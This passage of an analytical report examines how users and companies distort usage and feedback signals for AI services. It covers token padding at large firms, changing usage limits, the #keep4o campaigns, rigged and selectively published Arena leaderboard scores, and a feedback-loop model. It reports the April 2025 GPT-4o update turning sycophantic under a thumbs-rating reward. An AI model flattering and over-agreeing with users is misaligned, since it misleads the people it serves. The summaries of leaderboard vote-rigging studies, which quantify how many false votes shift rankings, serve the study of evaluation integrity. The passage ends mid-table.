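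- Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have begun asking customers to name their end customers and the volumes they need, to prevent overbooking, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026), which relays a report by Nikkei Asia.

The memory makers' action is the most persuasive evidence here, because a supplier has little reason to annoy its customers with such questions unless it takes the problem seriously. But none of these accounts gives a number of duplicate orders, so they show that suppliers fear double ordering but not how much of it there is.

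The last memory boom shows why they are worried. According to Tom's Hardware, customers overbooked and stockpiled memory during the pandemic, then stopped restocking when their own orders fell. Memory sales had dropped by almost a third by the end of 2022, and manufacturers cut production. Here too, nobody has separated the effect of the stockpiles from the effect of the fall in demand.

Predictions of a similar collapse this time are conjecture. The newsletter writer gadallon, in *AI's Great Infrastructure Boom*, describes a simulation by Fransoo and colleagues in which orders for AI chips swing far out of step with deliveries, leading to overcapacity from about 2025. The simulation shows that long delays could produce such a cycle, but the evidence that buyers are over-ordering AI chips is anecdotal. Gadallon also gives reasons to doubt a classic bullwhip, such as that cloud companies can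 rent one customer's unused capacity to another.

The memory shortage has so far outlasted at least one forecast. In February 2026, SMIC's management predicted that memory for phones and PCs would become easier to get in the third quarter, partly because distributors would sell hoarded stock once they thought prices had peaked, according to Dolphin Research's *SMIC (Trans)* (2026). In November, a Japanese distributor was turning away new customers because it couldn't fully supply its existing ones (Wang, 2026, *Japanese distributor turns away new customers as DDR5 prices double*). The head of the Taiwanese memory company Team Group expected the worst to last until mid-2027 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*).

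A long shortage could mean that real demand is even higher than suppliers thought, or that distributors expect prices to keep rising and are still holding on to stock. Telling these apart would require matching orders to the data centres and devices that eventually use the chips, much as Bray and colleagues matched orders to sales. The information that memory makers now demand from customers might make this possible, although no single maker can see the orders placed with its rivals.

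## Usage counts and limits in deployed AI services

AI providers meter every token they process, so they know much more about their customers' use than memory chip makers know about demand for their chips. But token counts don't show whether the use was productive or wasteful. In the first half of 2026, for example, employees at several large technology companies deliberately used more AI than their jobs required.

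### Leaderboards, padding and caps

Gergely writes in *The Pulse* that the e-commerce company Shopify probably built the first token leaderboard, in 2025. Microsoft had one by January 2026. Salesforce gave its engineers a screen widget that showed their AI spending next to the company's expected minimum of $170 a month across two coding tools.

A Meta employee built a dashboard called Claudeonomics, which tracked more than 85,000 colleagues and gave the top 250 titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, repeats a report by the news site The Information that Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that the top user used about 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average. Some people left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. The employee took the dashboard down in April, two days after the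 story appeared, and Meta said it had not asked for this.

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and early in 2026 it began to track token use on internal leaderboards. In May, the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* quoted employees who said colleagues were giving AI agents pointless work. Amazon had told staff that token counts would not affect their appraisals, but several employees believed managers looked at the counts anyway. One employee quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* inflated their ranking after being told in a performance review that they used AI too little.

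Engineers told Gergely how they inflated their AI usage. One at Microsoft asked an AI questions that the documentation already answered, had it prototype features with no intention of building them, and used an agent for jobs that were faster by hand. Engineers at Salesforce looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. If everyone did that, the average would keep rising. If they aimed 5% above it each month, an average of $170 would grow to about $305 within a year, even though nobody needed more AI.

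High costs then led companies to limit use. Uber spent its annual budget for two coding tools in four months and limited each employee to $1,500 a month. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AT&T, Meta and Walmart were also restricting use by June. A consultant at Bain told the Associated Press that her large clients' token costs had been doubling "almost every other month". In her example, $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers comes to $4 million a month that no manager had planned for. The AP's report, *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (ABC News, 2026), describes a fashion that lasted only from spring to summer.

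Amazon closed its leaderboard, KiroRank, in May. According to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff in a message that inflated use had cost the company money and asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Amazon also said the leaderboard had never been an official tool.

Employees padded their AI use to gain status, please their managers or protect their jobs, not in response to scarcity. They had no reason to care how Anthropic or OpenAI interpreted the usage data, but their padding made those data less reliable as a side effect.

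### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law* is the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about monetary policy in the 1970s.

Token use may at first have been a reasonable measure of whether engineers had learned to work with AI tools, since those who had found good uses for them used more tokens. Once employers rewarded the count itself, engineers could raise it without learning to use the tools well. Gergely compares token counts to lines of code, an older measure of programmers' productivity that anyone can inflate by writing unnecessary code.

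The law is too strong if it means that a targeted measure becomes worthless. In October 2026 Amazon published a memo in which Terk Terkowitz, one of its senior engineers, called token counts a "deeply flawed" way to judge productivity. But he also wrote that measures of AI adoption still correlate well with useful output, according to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026). He suggested that managers look at the heaviest and lightest users on their teams and find out why they differ.

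The incentive also has some merit. In *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026), the analyst Gil Luria thought the practice unhealthy but pointed out that most people won't try a new way of working without some push. Shopify seems to have handled the incentive better than the others. Its head of engineering asked the heaviest users what they were doing, which would have made padding their usage embarrassing, and the company later renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition.

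### What the counts would have told a provider

A provider that looked only at token counts would have seen demand surge and then slow when employers imposed caps. Suppose customers' real needs grow by 10% between January and April and by another 10% by July, while padding adds 30% to use in April and nothing in July. If January's use is 100, the provider sees 143 in April and 121 in July. It would conclude that demand rose by 43% and then fell by 15%, although real needs grew steadily. These numbers are invented because nobody has published the real share of padding.

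Padding can also mislead a provider about what people use AI for. The Microsoft engineer's habits would look like growing demand for prototypes and help with documentation. One Meta engineer suspected that the company wanted the leaderboard to generate records of AI-assisted coding that it could use to train its own coding model. If the engineer is right, part of the training data came from people who didn't care whether the code worked.

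Converting tokens into money adds more uncertainty. Gergely estimates Meta's 60.2 trillion tokens would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, which implies $15 per million tokens. Munis prices the top user's tokens at $5 per million, and at that rate Meta's total would be about $300 million. Gergely thinks discounts could have cut the actual bill to somewhere above $100 million. Prices vary by model, and providers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, so the same count can correspond to very different revenue.

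ABC News reports that the trend raised Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue, but doesn't say by how much. The most useful estimate, from *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026), is that Meta accounts for 3–5% of Anthropic's business. Even if half of Meta's spending was waste, the waste would make up at most 2.5% of Anthropic's revenue. Other companies' padding would add to this, but most of them used far less than Meta.

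Huang and colleagues spoke to more than 50 companies and concluded that the headlines were exaggerated. They blame poor incentives and lax oversight at a few firms, and report that most employees at many organisations stay well below their spending caps. Huang and colleagues aren't neutral, because they sell research to investors and were forecasting further growth for the AI labs. Still, Luria also doubted that the big technology companies accounted for a disproportionate share of the labs' revenue.

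Osmonbekov repeats an Axios report that an unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it had set no limits. This figure deserves less weight, since it would exceed Meta's whole bill by most of the estimates above and nothing suggests that the company's staff deliberately padded their use.

Caps then distorted the count in the other direction. At one aerospace manufacturer, some heavy users spent their new $250 monthly allowance in four days. At companies that subscribe to Microsoft 365, employees have unlimited access to the standard Copilot chatbot, so some draft their ideas there and save their metered tokens for Claude or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Anthropic or OpenAI then records less usage from these employees than it would without a cap, and Microsoft records more.

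### Limits that keep changing

AI providers limit how much individual subscribers can use their services. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has a five-hour limit and a weekly limit. The five-hour window starts with the user's first message and restricts short bursts of heavy use. Anthropic introduced the weekly limit in August 2025.

On 29 August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would permanently raise the standard weekly limit by 25% from 14 September. The notice, which Reece (2026) quotes, added that this was a 17% reduction from the limit then in force. Both figures are correct because a temporary increase was in effect. If the old standard is 100, the temporary limit was 150 and the new standard was 125. *The Raise That Is a Cut* (paddo, 2026) points out that the temporary increase had lasted four months because Anthropic kept postponing its end.

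OpenAI removed the five-hour limit on Codex and ChatGPT Work in July and restored it for Plus subscribers in August. Thibault Sottiaux, who runs Codex, said the limit would help OpenAI manage its computing power while keeping weekly allowances generous. He also said that newer and more casual users often used up their weekly allowance by accident (Gangwar, 2026, *Bad news*). Subscribers to the more expensive Pro plans remained exempt.

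| Date in 2026 | Service | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Claude Code | Five-hour allowance permanently doubled |
| 13 May | Claude Code | Weekly limit temporarily raised by 50% |
| 13 July | Codex | Five-hour limit temporarily removed |
| 25 August | Codex and ChatGPT Work | Five-hour limit restored for Plus |
| 14 September | Claude Code | Weekly limit set 25% above the old standard |
| By 1 December | ChatGPT and Codex | Shared allowance, which GPT-6.2 can use up to 40% faster |
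| 1 December | Google AI Ultra | Users report quotas 40% lower |

The last two changes left users unsure of what they were paying for. An allowance that runs out 40% faster covers about 29% less work. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* describes ChatGPT subscribers who couldn't see how OpenAI calculated their use. The evidence on Google is weaker because TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’* relies on complaints and screenshots from users who noticed the drop themselves after the monthly reset. Some of these users had only just left ChatGPT because of its new limits. This kind of switching can make a cut by one provider look like new demand to another.

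### How subscribers respond

These limits should distort behaviour differently from the quota requests discussed earlier. Everyone on the same plan gets the same allowance, so nobody gains by claiming to need more. None of these notices ties next month's allowance to this month's use, so users lack the motive car dealers had under turn-and-earn to run up use in a quiet period. But a user can still gain by changing when she uses the service or by holding more than one account.

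Unused allowance normally expires, so a programmer with half his weekly allowance left on the last evening may give an agent a job he would otherwise have skipped. A programmer who runs low in midweek may postpone work that matters. Users may also time their messages around Claude's five-hour window, which starts with the first message. Someone who wants to start work at nine can send a trivial message at six, so that her allowance renews at eleven instead of at two in the afternoon. These are predictions from the rules, and there is little evidence that people behave this way.

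Vonk (2026) gives the clearest first-hand account in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*. Vonk schedules heavy work just after the weekly limit resets, when there is enough allowance for an agent to spend two hours on a large body of code. That shifts the work within the week but doesn't necessarily increase it. A provider that planned capacity from Vonk's busiest day would overestimate Vonk's average daily needs.

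OpenAI's unscheduled resets gave Codex users a stronger reason to use their allowance quickly. Sottiaux often renewed everyone's weekly allowance early. If he renewed it after three days, a user who had already used everything gained a full week's allowance, while one who had spread her use evenly gained only three-sevenths of that. 凤凰网's *Codex恢复5小时限额，用户哀嚎* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Plus subscribers often used a week's allowance in one day and then waited for a reset. The five-hour limit made this harder by stopping them from using the whole allowance at once.

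The same report describes a trade in cheap accounts that people use for a day and discard. When OpenAI removed the five-hour limit, one user joked that these accounts had become five times as valuable, since a buyer could now use far more of the allowance in a day. A provider may mistake ten such accounts for ten new customers who all lost interest the next day, and so overestimate both demand and cancellations, like the manufacturer who overlooks duplicate orders.

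凤凰网 suggests that OpenAI restored the limit partly to stop these practices. This is plausible, but Gangwar doesn't include it among the reasons Sottiaux gave. The report also gives no figures for throwaway accounts or for users who rushed to use up their allowance.

Temporary increases in usage limits may also have encouraged hoarding, since Anthropic's repeated extensions gave Claude Code users several deadlines in one summer. No one appears to have published figures that would show whether this happened, and there is no good evidence that subscribers run agents just to secure capacity for later.

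### What anyone has measured

The best evidence on AI use comes from billing and usage records, but the published records don't separate padding from real work. Huang and colleagues report that among customers of Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, those at the 99th percentile spend almost $90,000 a year per employee on AI, those at the 90th about $7,300, and the median customer $136. The first figure is about $7,500 a month, the amount Constantin gives for the "most AI-obsessed" firms. Coverage of the episode therefore described companies that were far from typical.

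| Evidence, strongest first | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records: Ramp's data, Meta's dashboard | How much companies spent or used | How much of the use was padding |
| Interviews: Huang and colleagues' talks with more than 50 companies | Caps are common, and some staff work around them | How many staff do so, and how much they shift |
| Company statements: Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI | Padding cost Amazon money; when limits changed | The size of the cost; unstated reasons for the changes |
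| Individual accounts: engineers, Vonk, complaints online | How people pad, time or split their use | How common this is |

No one seems to have published a measurement of how far usage limits distort token counts. OpenAI could make one from its own records, because in August it restored the five-hour limit for Plus subscribers but not for Pro subscribers, and it could compare how the two groups' use changed. Pro subscribers are heavier users, but the two groups' behaviour before the change would help to correct for such differences. Any provider could also check whether subscribers with plenty of allowance left run more jobs in the last hours before it expires, and whether they keep or discard the results.

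### Gaming in shared computing clusters

People who share computers within an organisation have gamed the rules for longer. In the 2011 paper *Dominant Resource Fairness*, Ali Ghodsi and colleagues describe two cases they learned of from operators of large clusters.

The first was at Yahoo, where a cluster ran jobs in two stages. A "map" stage processed the raw records, and a "reduce" stage combined the results. Each stage had its own share of the machines. One user noticed that other people's jobs were crowding the map machines, so he wrote his programs to do nearly all their work in the reduce stage. The cluster's records would have shown demand for reduce machines that existed only because the map machines were crowded.

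In the second case, a large search company gave people dedicated machines only if they could guarantee to keep them busy. Users added infinite loops to their code so that the machines looked fully occupied while doing useless work.

Ghodsi and colleagues used these cases to argue for a strategyproof way of dividing machines, but they didn't measure how common such tricks were. Unlike the token episode, though, these cases show people wasting computing power *because* it was scarce. The infinite loops closely resemble the pointless agents at Amazon, except that the users wanted to keep their machines, not to impress a manager.

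## Ratings, votes and reactions to policy changes in deployed AI services

Unlike padded token use, ratings, votes and complaints cost almost nothing to produce. Companies have nevertheless changed their products because of them.

### Thumbs ratings in the GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several rewards, including ones for correctness, safety and user approval. The weights on these rewards determine which behaviour the model learns when the rewards conflict. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward, together with other changes, weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

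Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer four points higher. The flattering answer then gets the higher combined score if the thumbs reward has more than a fifth of the total weight. OpenAI has not published the actual weights, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings.

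OpenAI's other checks gave only a weak warning. The model generally did well on automated tests of behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The expert testers, whose unease OpenAI overruled, had not explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

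OpenAI changed the model's system prompt the night before it began to withdraw the update. It then promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when trial users liked the model. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to add a trial phase for volunteers. Those volunteers would know that OpenAI was paying attention to their feedback, so they might have more reason than ordinary users to rate answers in ways meant to influence the next version.

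None of this is evidence that users acted strategically. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, and users' sincere liking for agreeable answers is enough to explain their ratings. The episode shows that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can help change a model that 500 million people used each week. False ratings would enter training the same way, though one user's false ratings would matter mainly on topics that few others rate.

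### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, people posted petitions and testimonials, many under the hashtag #keep4o on the social network X. OpenAI brought the model back within days, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, and it did so.

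Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the campaign, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the hashtag for eight months and collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts, almost ten per account. Posting surged when OpenAI first removed the model and peaked around its final retirement.

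Of the campaign posts that made a specific demand, 46% called on OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42% asked it to restore or keep GPT-4o. Only about 2% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. These percentages are rough, because Wu used an AI model to sort the posts and has so far checked only part of its work against a person's. Some users tried to recreate GPT-4o themselves before it disappeared, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

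OpenAI (2026) says that it restored GPT-4o in 2025 because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth, and that their feedback directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. When it retired GPT-4o for good, it argued that these improvements were now in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose the old model each day. OpenAI therefore seems to have given usage more weight in 2026 than it did in 2025, when complaints seem to have decided whether GPT-4o stayed.

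Both signals are hard to interpret. The number of posts is a poor guide to the number of unhappy users, since a few thousand accounts wrote all of them and Lai's sample includes automated accounts. The 0.1% share may understate how much people wanted GPT-4o, because most users couldn't choose it. If one user in twenty paid for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch away from the user's chosen model during sensitive or emotional conversations. Many people valued GPT-4o for those conversations, so the switching may have given them less reason to select it.

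The campaigners behaved strategically in that they posted to change OpenAI's decision, but that doesn't make their complaints false. Lai points out that people may exaggerate grief or outrage for a public audience, but neither study could measure how often they did. OpenAI's reversal in 2025 may also have enlarged the second campaign by showing users that protest works. However, users also had more at stake in the second campaign because they had little reason to expect another reprieve.

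Lai attributes the protest partly to how OpenAI removed users' choice of model. If so, the volume of complaints reflected how OpenAI made the change as well as what users thought of GPT-5. Sincere users can also be wrong about what has changed. Many called the newer models cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of successive GPT models, disputes that they had lost empathy, as its title indicates.

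Neither Lai nor Wu examined whether supporters also sent GPT-4o pointless requests to keep its traffic up. If they did, the extra traffic did not prevent the model's retirement.

### False votes on Arena

OpenAI could at least see which accounts were using GPT-4o. Almost anyone can vote on Arena, and a high rank there is valuable to the model's developer. Outsiders can profit from the ranking too. Struct's *Will Mistral have the best AI model at the end of January* lists a betting market that used Arena scores to decide the winner and had $266,000 in trading volume.

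*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates how many false votes it would take to change a model's rank on a leaderboard, using simulations and past votes to avoid disturbing the real site. Moving a model from second place to first took 696 false votes, and moving one from fifth to first took 3,127. Because the target model appears in few comparisons, an attacker would have had to start about 206,000 of them to cast those 3,127 votes.

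In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and found that efficient strategies could improve a model's rank with a few hundred false votes. In one demonstration, a model rose 15 places over about 27,000 new votes.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that false votes could raise a model by up to 20 places, or by up to 45 when combined with two other kinds of manipulation. These are the largest effects in the three studies, but the researchers measured them by adding up to 10,000 votes to a dataset of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Gains of two or three places needed fewer than 2,000 added votes. Arena has since collected far more votes, so the same number of false votes would presumably have less effect on the live site, especially for models with many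 votes.

All these results concern possible attacks rather than observed ones. In January 2025 Arena's operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking, but that statement is now almost two years old and covers only attempts they had noticed. At the time, they already limited how fast people could vote and looked for bots and malicious users, and they were adding logins and further checks.

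A supporter who votes for a favourite company's model whatever it writes misreports in the same way as a paid attacker, but on a smaller scale. The simulations can't show how many voters do this. If rival companies have similar numbers of such supporters, their votes may partly cancel out, whereas an organised campaign pushes in one direction.

### Choosing which version to publish

Developers can raise a score without false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* analysed two million Arena comparisons and found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models leading up to the release of Llama 4 in 2025. Google tested ten between January and March.

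Part of what a company gains by publishing only its best private score comes from chance. Suppose a company enters identical copies of a model, and chance typically moves each score about 10 points up or down (one standard error). On average, the better of two copies will score about 6 points too high, and the best of ten about 15. When the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model on the real site, the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

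LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the two scores' margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, but a company can exploit that noise by testing several versions and publishing the one that scores highest. A better defence is that the error shrinks as the published model collects new votes. LMArena calculates that a company that tests 50 versions gains only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and less as more votes arrive.

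The researchers' own estimates are larger but inconsistent. The paper's summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while its main text gives about 50 points from twenty. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical critique, argues that the simulation behind the 100-point figure drew scores at random, and that the size of the gain depended entirely on how widely the researchers let those scores vary.

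The two sides also measured different things. The critique's simulation used identical models, so any gain was luck. The researchers' simulation used a family of models that differ in quality, so the best version really does appeal more to Arena's voters. In the researchers' second test on the site, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is reasonable if Arena's voters want what most users want. But if voters are too fond of flattering answers, for example, private testing helps a company find its most flattering version, and more votes won't correct the error.

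Companies also learn from the votes and requests that Arena passes on to them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data. In an experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, and its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't prove that the model would do better with human voters. The researchers reply, in effect, that scores on the test closely track Arena's ranking. That correlation might weaken once companies train for the test.

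Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in LMArena's rankings, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena says that any company may test as many versions as the site has capacity for, and that this policy has been public since March 2024. The researchers found no private tests by academic labs and suspect that only some developers knew they could run them. LMArena promised to state the rule more clearly. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first replies ignored the main issue, that its rules encouraged companies to pick their best result and hide the rest.

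### Opting out and leaving

People who opt out of training or cancel a subscription make the remaining data less representative. Suppose users are evenly split between preferring short and long answers, and a fifth of them opt out. If 70% of those who opt out prefer short answers, only 45% of the remaining users do. A developer who trains on the remaining users' conversations will conclude that most people want long answers, even though nobody has given a false rating.

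Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published how many users opt out of training or how those users differ from others. Most of them probably opt out for privacy rather than to influence the next model. A strategic user might opt back in if the company changed its policy, whereas someone who opted out for privacy might not.

Cancellations over identity checks are also hard to interpret. By January 2026 OpenAI was using software in most countries to predict whether a user was under 18. If an AI company asks users to prove their age or identity, some may leave because they don't want to hand over a document. Others may cancel in protest and plan to return if the company drops the check. Unless the company asks why they left, both groups look like customers who disliked the model or its price. Online complaints are a poor guide to the number of such cancellations, since some users may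 announce that they are leaving but stay, while others may leave without saying anything.

### Holding back under surveillance

People can also keep using a service but avoid certain subjects. *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022) defines self-censorship as withholding or falsifying what one says for fear of the consequences. In interviews for *User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI* (2024), some chatbot users described this kind of unease. One man asked the chatbot BlenderBot for help getting a pay rise and later worried that it might contact his boss.

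Interviews can't show how common this is, but researchers have measured changes in behaviour after people learned of government surveillance. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was monitoring internet use on a large scale. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as dirty bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles, which were legal to read, had 81 million views in that time.

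Average monthly views were about 527,000 (19.5%) lower after the disclosures, according to a passage from Penney's paper quoted in Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) gives the fall as nearly 30%. The first figure compares the averages before and after, while the second presumably comes from Penney's statistical model, which also allows for existing trends.

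Public interest in terrorism might have fallen anyway, so Penney compared Wikipedia's terrorism articles with articles about US security forces, which readers had less reason to avoid. The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds* reports that views of the security articles fell much less. This makes self-censorship a more likely explanation, although the news may also affect views of the two groups differently.

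Other evidence suggests smaller effects in the same direction. Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, compared Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries before and after the disclosures. The Standard reports that earlier research found a 5% fall in sensitive searches. In a Pew Research Center survey, 22% of American adults said they had changed how they used phones, email, search engines or other technology at least somewhat. People may misremember such changes, or claim them because they think they should have made them.

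The consequences can be greater where people fear arrest. *Self-Censorship Under Law* examines Turkish Twitter users after the 2016 coup attempt, when the government arrested thousands of people. Users posted fewer tweets on some sensitive subjects and deleted many old ones. Deleting old tweets can distort a developer's records of the past as well as the present.

Some chatbot users will probably avoid sensitive subjects if they expect a company to read or report their conversations. The size of the effect is much less certain. People often reveal more about themselves to a chatbot than in a Wikipedia search, which could make them more cautious. But many may fear a company less than a government, or forget about the monitoring once they are used to the service.

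### Why flagged conversations might fall

After a company announces stricter monitoring, the number of flagged conversations may fall because lawful users stay away, and the company may mistake this for a reduction in misuse. The evidence from Wikipedia suggests this possibility, since the readers who stayed away were, as far as anyone knows, mostly people with lawful reasons to read.

Suppose a service has a million conversations a month, and its software flags 2,000 of them. Half of those are real misuse, and the rest are harmless, such as a nurse's questions about overdoses. After the service announces a policy change, the software flags only 1,400 a month. At least four changes could cause that drop.

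| What happened | Flagged misuse | Flagged but harmless | Misuse the software missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Less misuse | 400 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Users of both kinds left | 700 | 700 | 0 |
| Harmless users became more guarded | 1,000 | 400 | 0 |
| Misusers became more guarded | 400 | 1,000 | 600 |

Only the first change clearly makes people safer. If users leave, some of the misuse may continue on another service. If harmless users become more guarded, misuse is as common as before and the nurse no longer gets her answer. If misusers become more guarded, the same amount of misuse occurs and the company knows less about it.

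Dividing the number of flags by the total number of conversations helps only a little. If a tenth of users left at random, the number of flags would fall by a tenth but the rate would stay the same. But the rate falls if the people who leave were more likely than others to trigger a flag, which is plausible when they leave because of monitoring. A change to the software or to the model's refusals can also change the rate, even if users behave as before.

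A company can learn more by having people review the flagged conversations. In this example, 50% of them involve real misuse at first. That share falls to 29% if misuse declines, stays at 50% if both kinds of user leave equally, and rises to 71% if harmless users become more guarded. But it also falls to 29% if misusers become more guarded, so the best and worst outcomes look the same.

To tell those two apart, reviewers would have to look for misuse in conversations the software did not flag. With 600 missed cases among almost a million conversations, a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain one or none. A much larger sample would give a better answer, but users who learned that people were reading ordinary conversations would have another reason to hold back.

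## Which feedback pipelines amplify distortion

When a company changes a limit or a safeguard because of what users did, users react to the change, and their reaction becomes the company's next piece of evidence. As this repeats, an initial error can shrink or grow, depending on how strongly each side reacts and how old the company's information is.

### A model of the loop

The model below is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any real service. A group of users needs *x* units of capacity, and their current limit is *q*. If the limit is too low, they exaggerate the shortfall and report a need of

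y = x + b(x − q),

where *b* measures how much they exaggerate. The developer then moves the limit towards the report:

next limit = q + k(y − q).

If *k* is 1, the developer grants exactly what users ask for. If *k* is 0.4, it closes 40% of the distance.

Combining the two formulas shows that each round multiplies the error *q* − *x* by 1 − k(1+b). The quantity k(1+b) is the *loop gain*. If it is below 1, the limit approaches the true need from one side. If it is between 1 and 2, the limit overshoots, but by less each time. If it is above 2, each overshoot is bigger than the last, so the loop never settles.

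Suppose users need 100, the limit is 80, and *b* is 1.5. They are 20 short, so they ask for 130.

| Developer's reaction | Loop gain | Limit in successive rounds |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 2.5 | 80, 130, 55, 167.5 |
| k = 0.4 | 1 | 80, 100, 100, 100 |
| k = 0.4, one round late | 1 | 80, 100, 120, 120, 100, 80, then the same again |
| k = 0.1, one round late | 0.25 | 80, 85, 90, 93.75, 96.25 |

If users were honest, granting their requests in full would give the right limit immediately. With these users, the error grows by half each round. After a limit of 167.5, the formula gives a negative limit, so the model no longer describes anything real.

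With *k* at 0.4, the developer gets the limit exactly right in one step. But if its figures are one round old, it raises the limit again after the shortage has ended, and the limit then cycles forever. One extra round of delay lowers the highest safe loop gain from 2 to 1.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proved the general rule in *PipeMare*, which studies neural networks that train on out-of-date information, a problem with the same equation. With τ rounds of delay, the loop gain must stay below 2 sin(π/(4τ+2)), which is about 0.62 for two rounds and 0.15 for ten.

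The effect of a delay depends on how many rounds of revision it spans. If usage figures arrive two weeks late, a developer who revises limits monthly is less than one round behind, while one who revises them weekly is two rounds behind. Revising more often therefore makes swings more likely unless each revision is also smaller.

Supply chain researchers have long analysed ordering this way. The textbook *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) calls control theory one of the most powerful tools for such problems and cites work from 1955. *Deepbullwhip* (2026) discusses an ordering rule with a setting much like *k*, and cites a finding that smaller reactions reduce the peaks but make stocks recover more slowly.

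### Where the model is too simple

The model assumes that users understate their need when supply is ample, so at a limit of 130 they report a need of only 55. That is reasonable for printers, because a reseller with surplus stock orders less for a while. But nobody can store unused quota, and Lee and colleagues note that the rationing game starts only when demand rises. If users with ample limits report their true need, the limit goes from 80 to 130 to 100 and stays there, even when the developer grants every request. If they never ask for a reduction, which seems likelier because keeping unused quota has no downside for them, the limit stops oscillating but stays permanently too high at 130.

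Real needs also change. Suppose users' need grows by 10 units each round and the developer's information is up to date. The limit ends up 10 units behind need when *k* is 0.4 and 40 behind when *k* is 0.1, and at the lower value users keep asking for 60 more than they need. A developer who reacts cautiously to avoid swings can therefore prolong the shortage that makes users exaggerate.

Finally, the model assumes that exaggeration is proportional to the shortfall. In Bray and colleagues' model of a run on a warehouse, by contrast, shops don't react until stock falls to a critical level, and then they all react at once. Nobody seems to have measured *b* or *k* for an AI service, so the proportional model can suggest which features of a pipeline are dangerous but can't predict how large the swings will be.

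### Five pipelines compared

The table compares five pipelines on the features that matter most. How much weight one user has and whether users act together determine how large a distortion can be. Delay and the frequency of revision affect whether it grows. An independent check gives the developer a chance to notice it. "AI" marks what researchers measured in AI systems or companies report about their own, "elsewhere" marks measurements from other fields, and "inferred" marks judgements without direct measurement.

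| Pipeline | Influence of one user | Do users act together? | Delay | How often re-estimated | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
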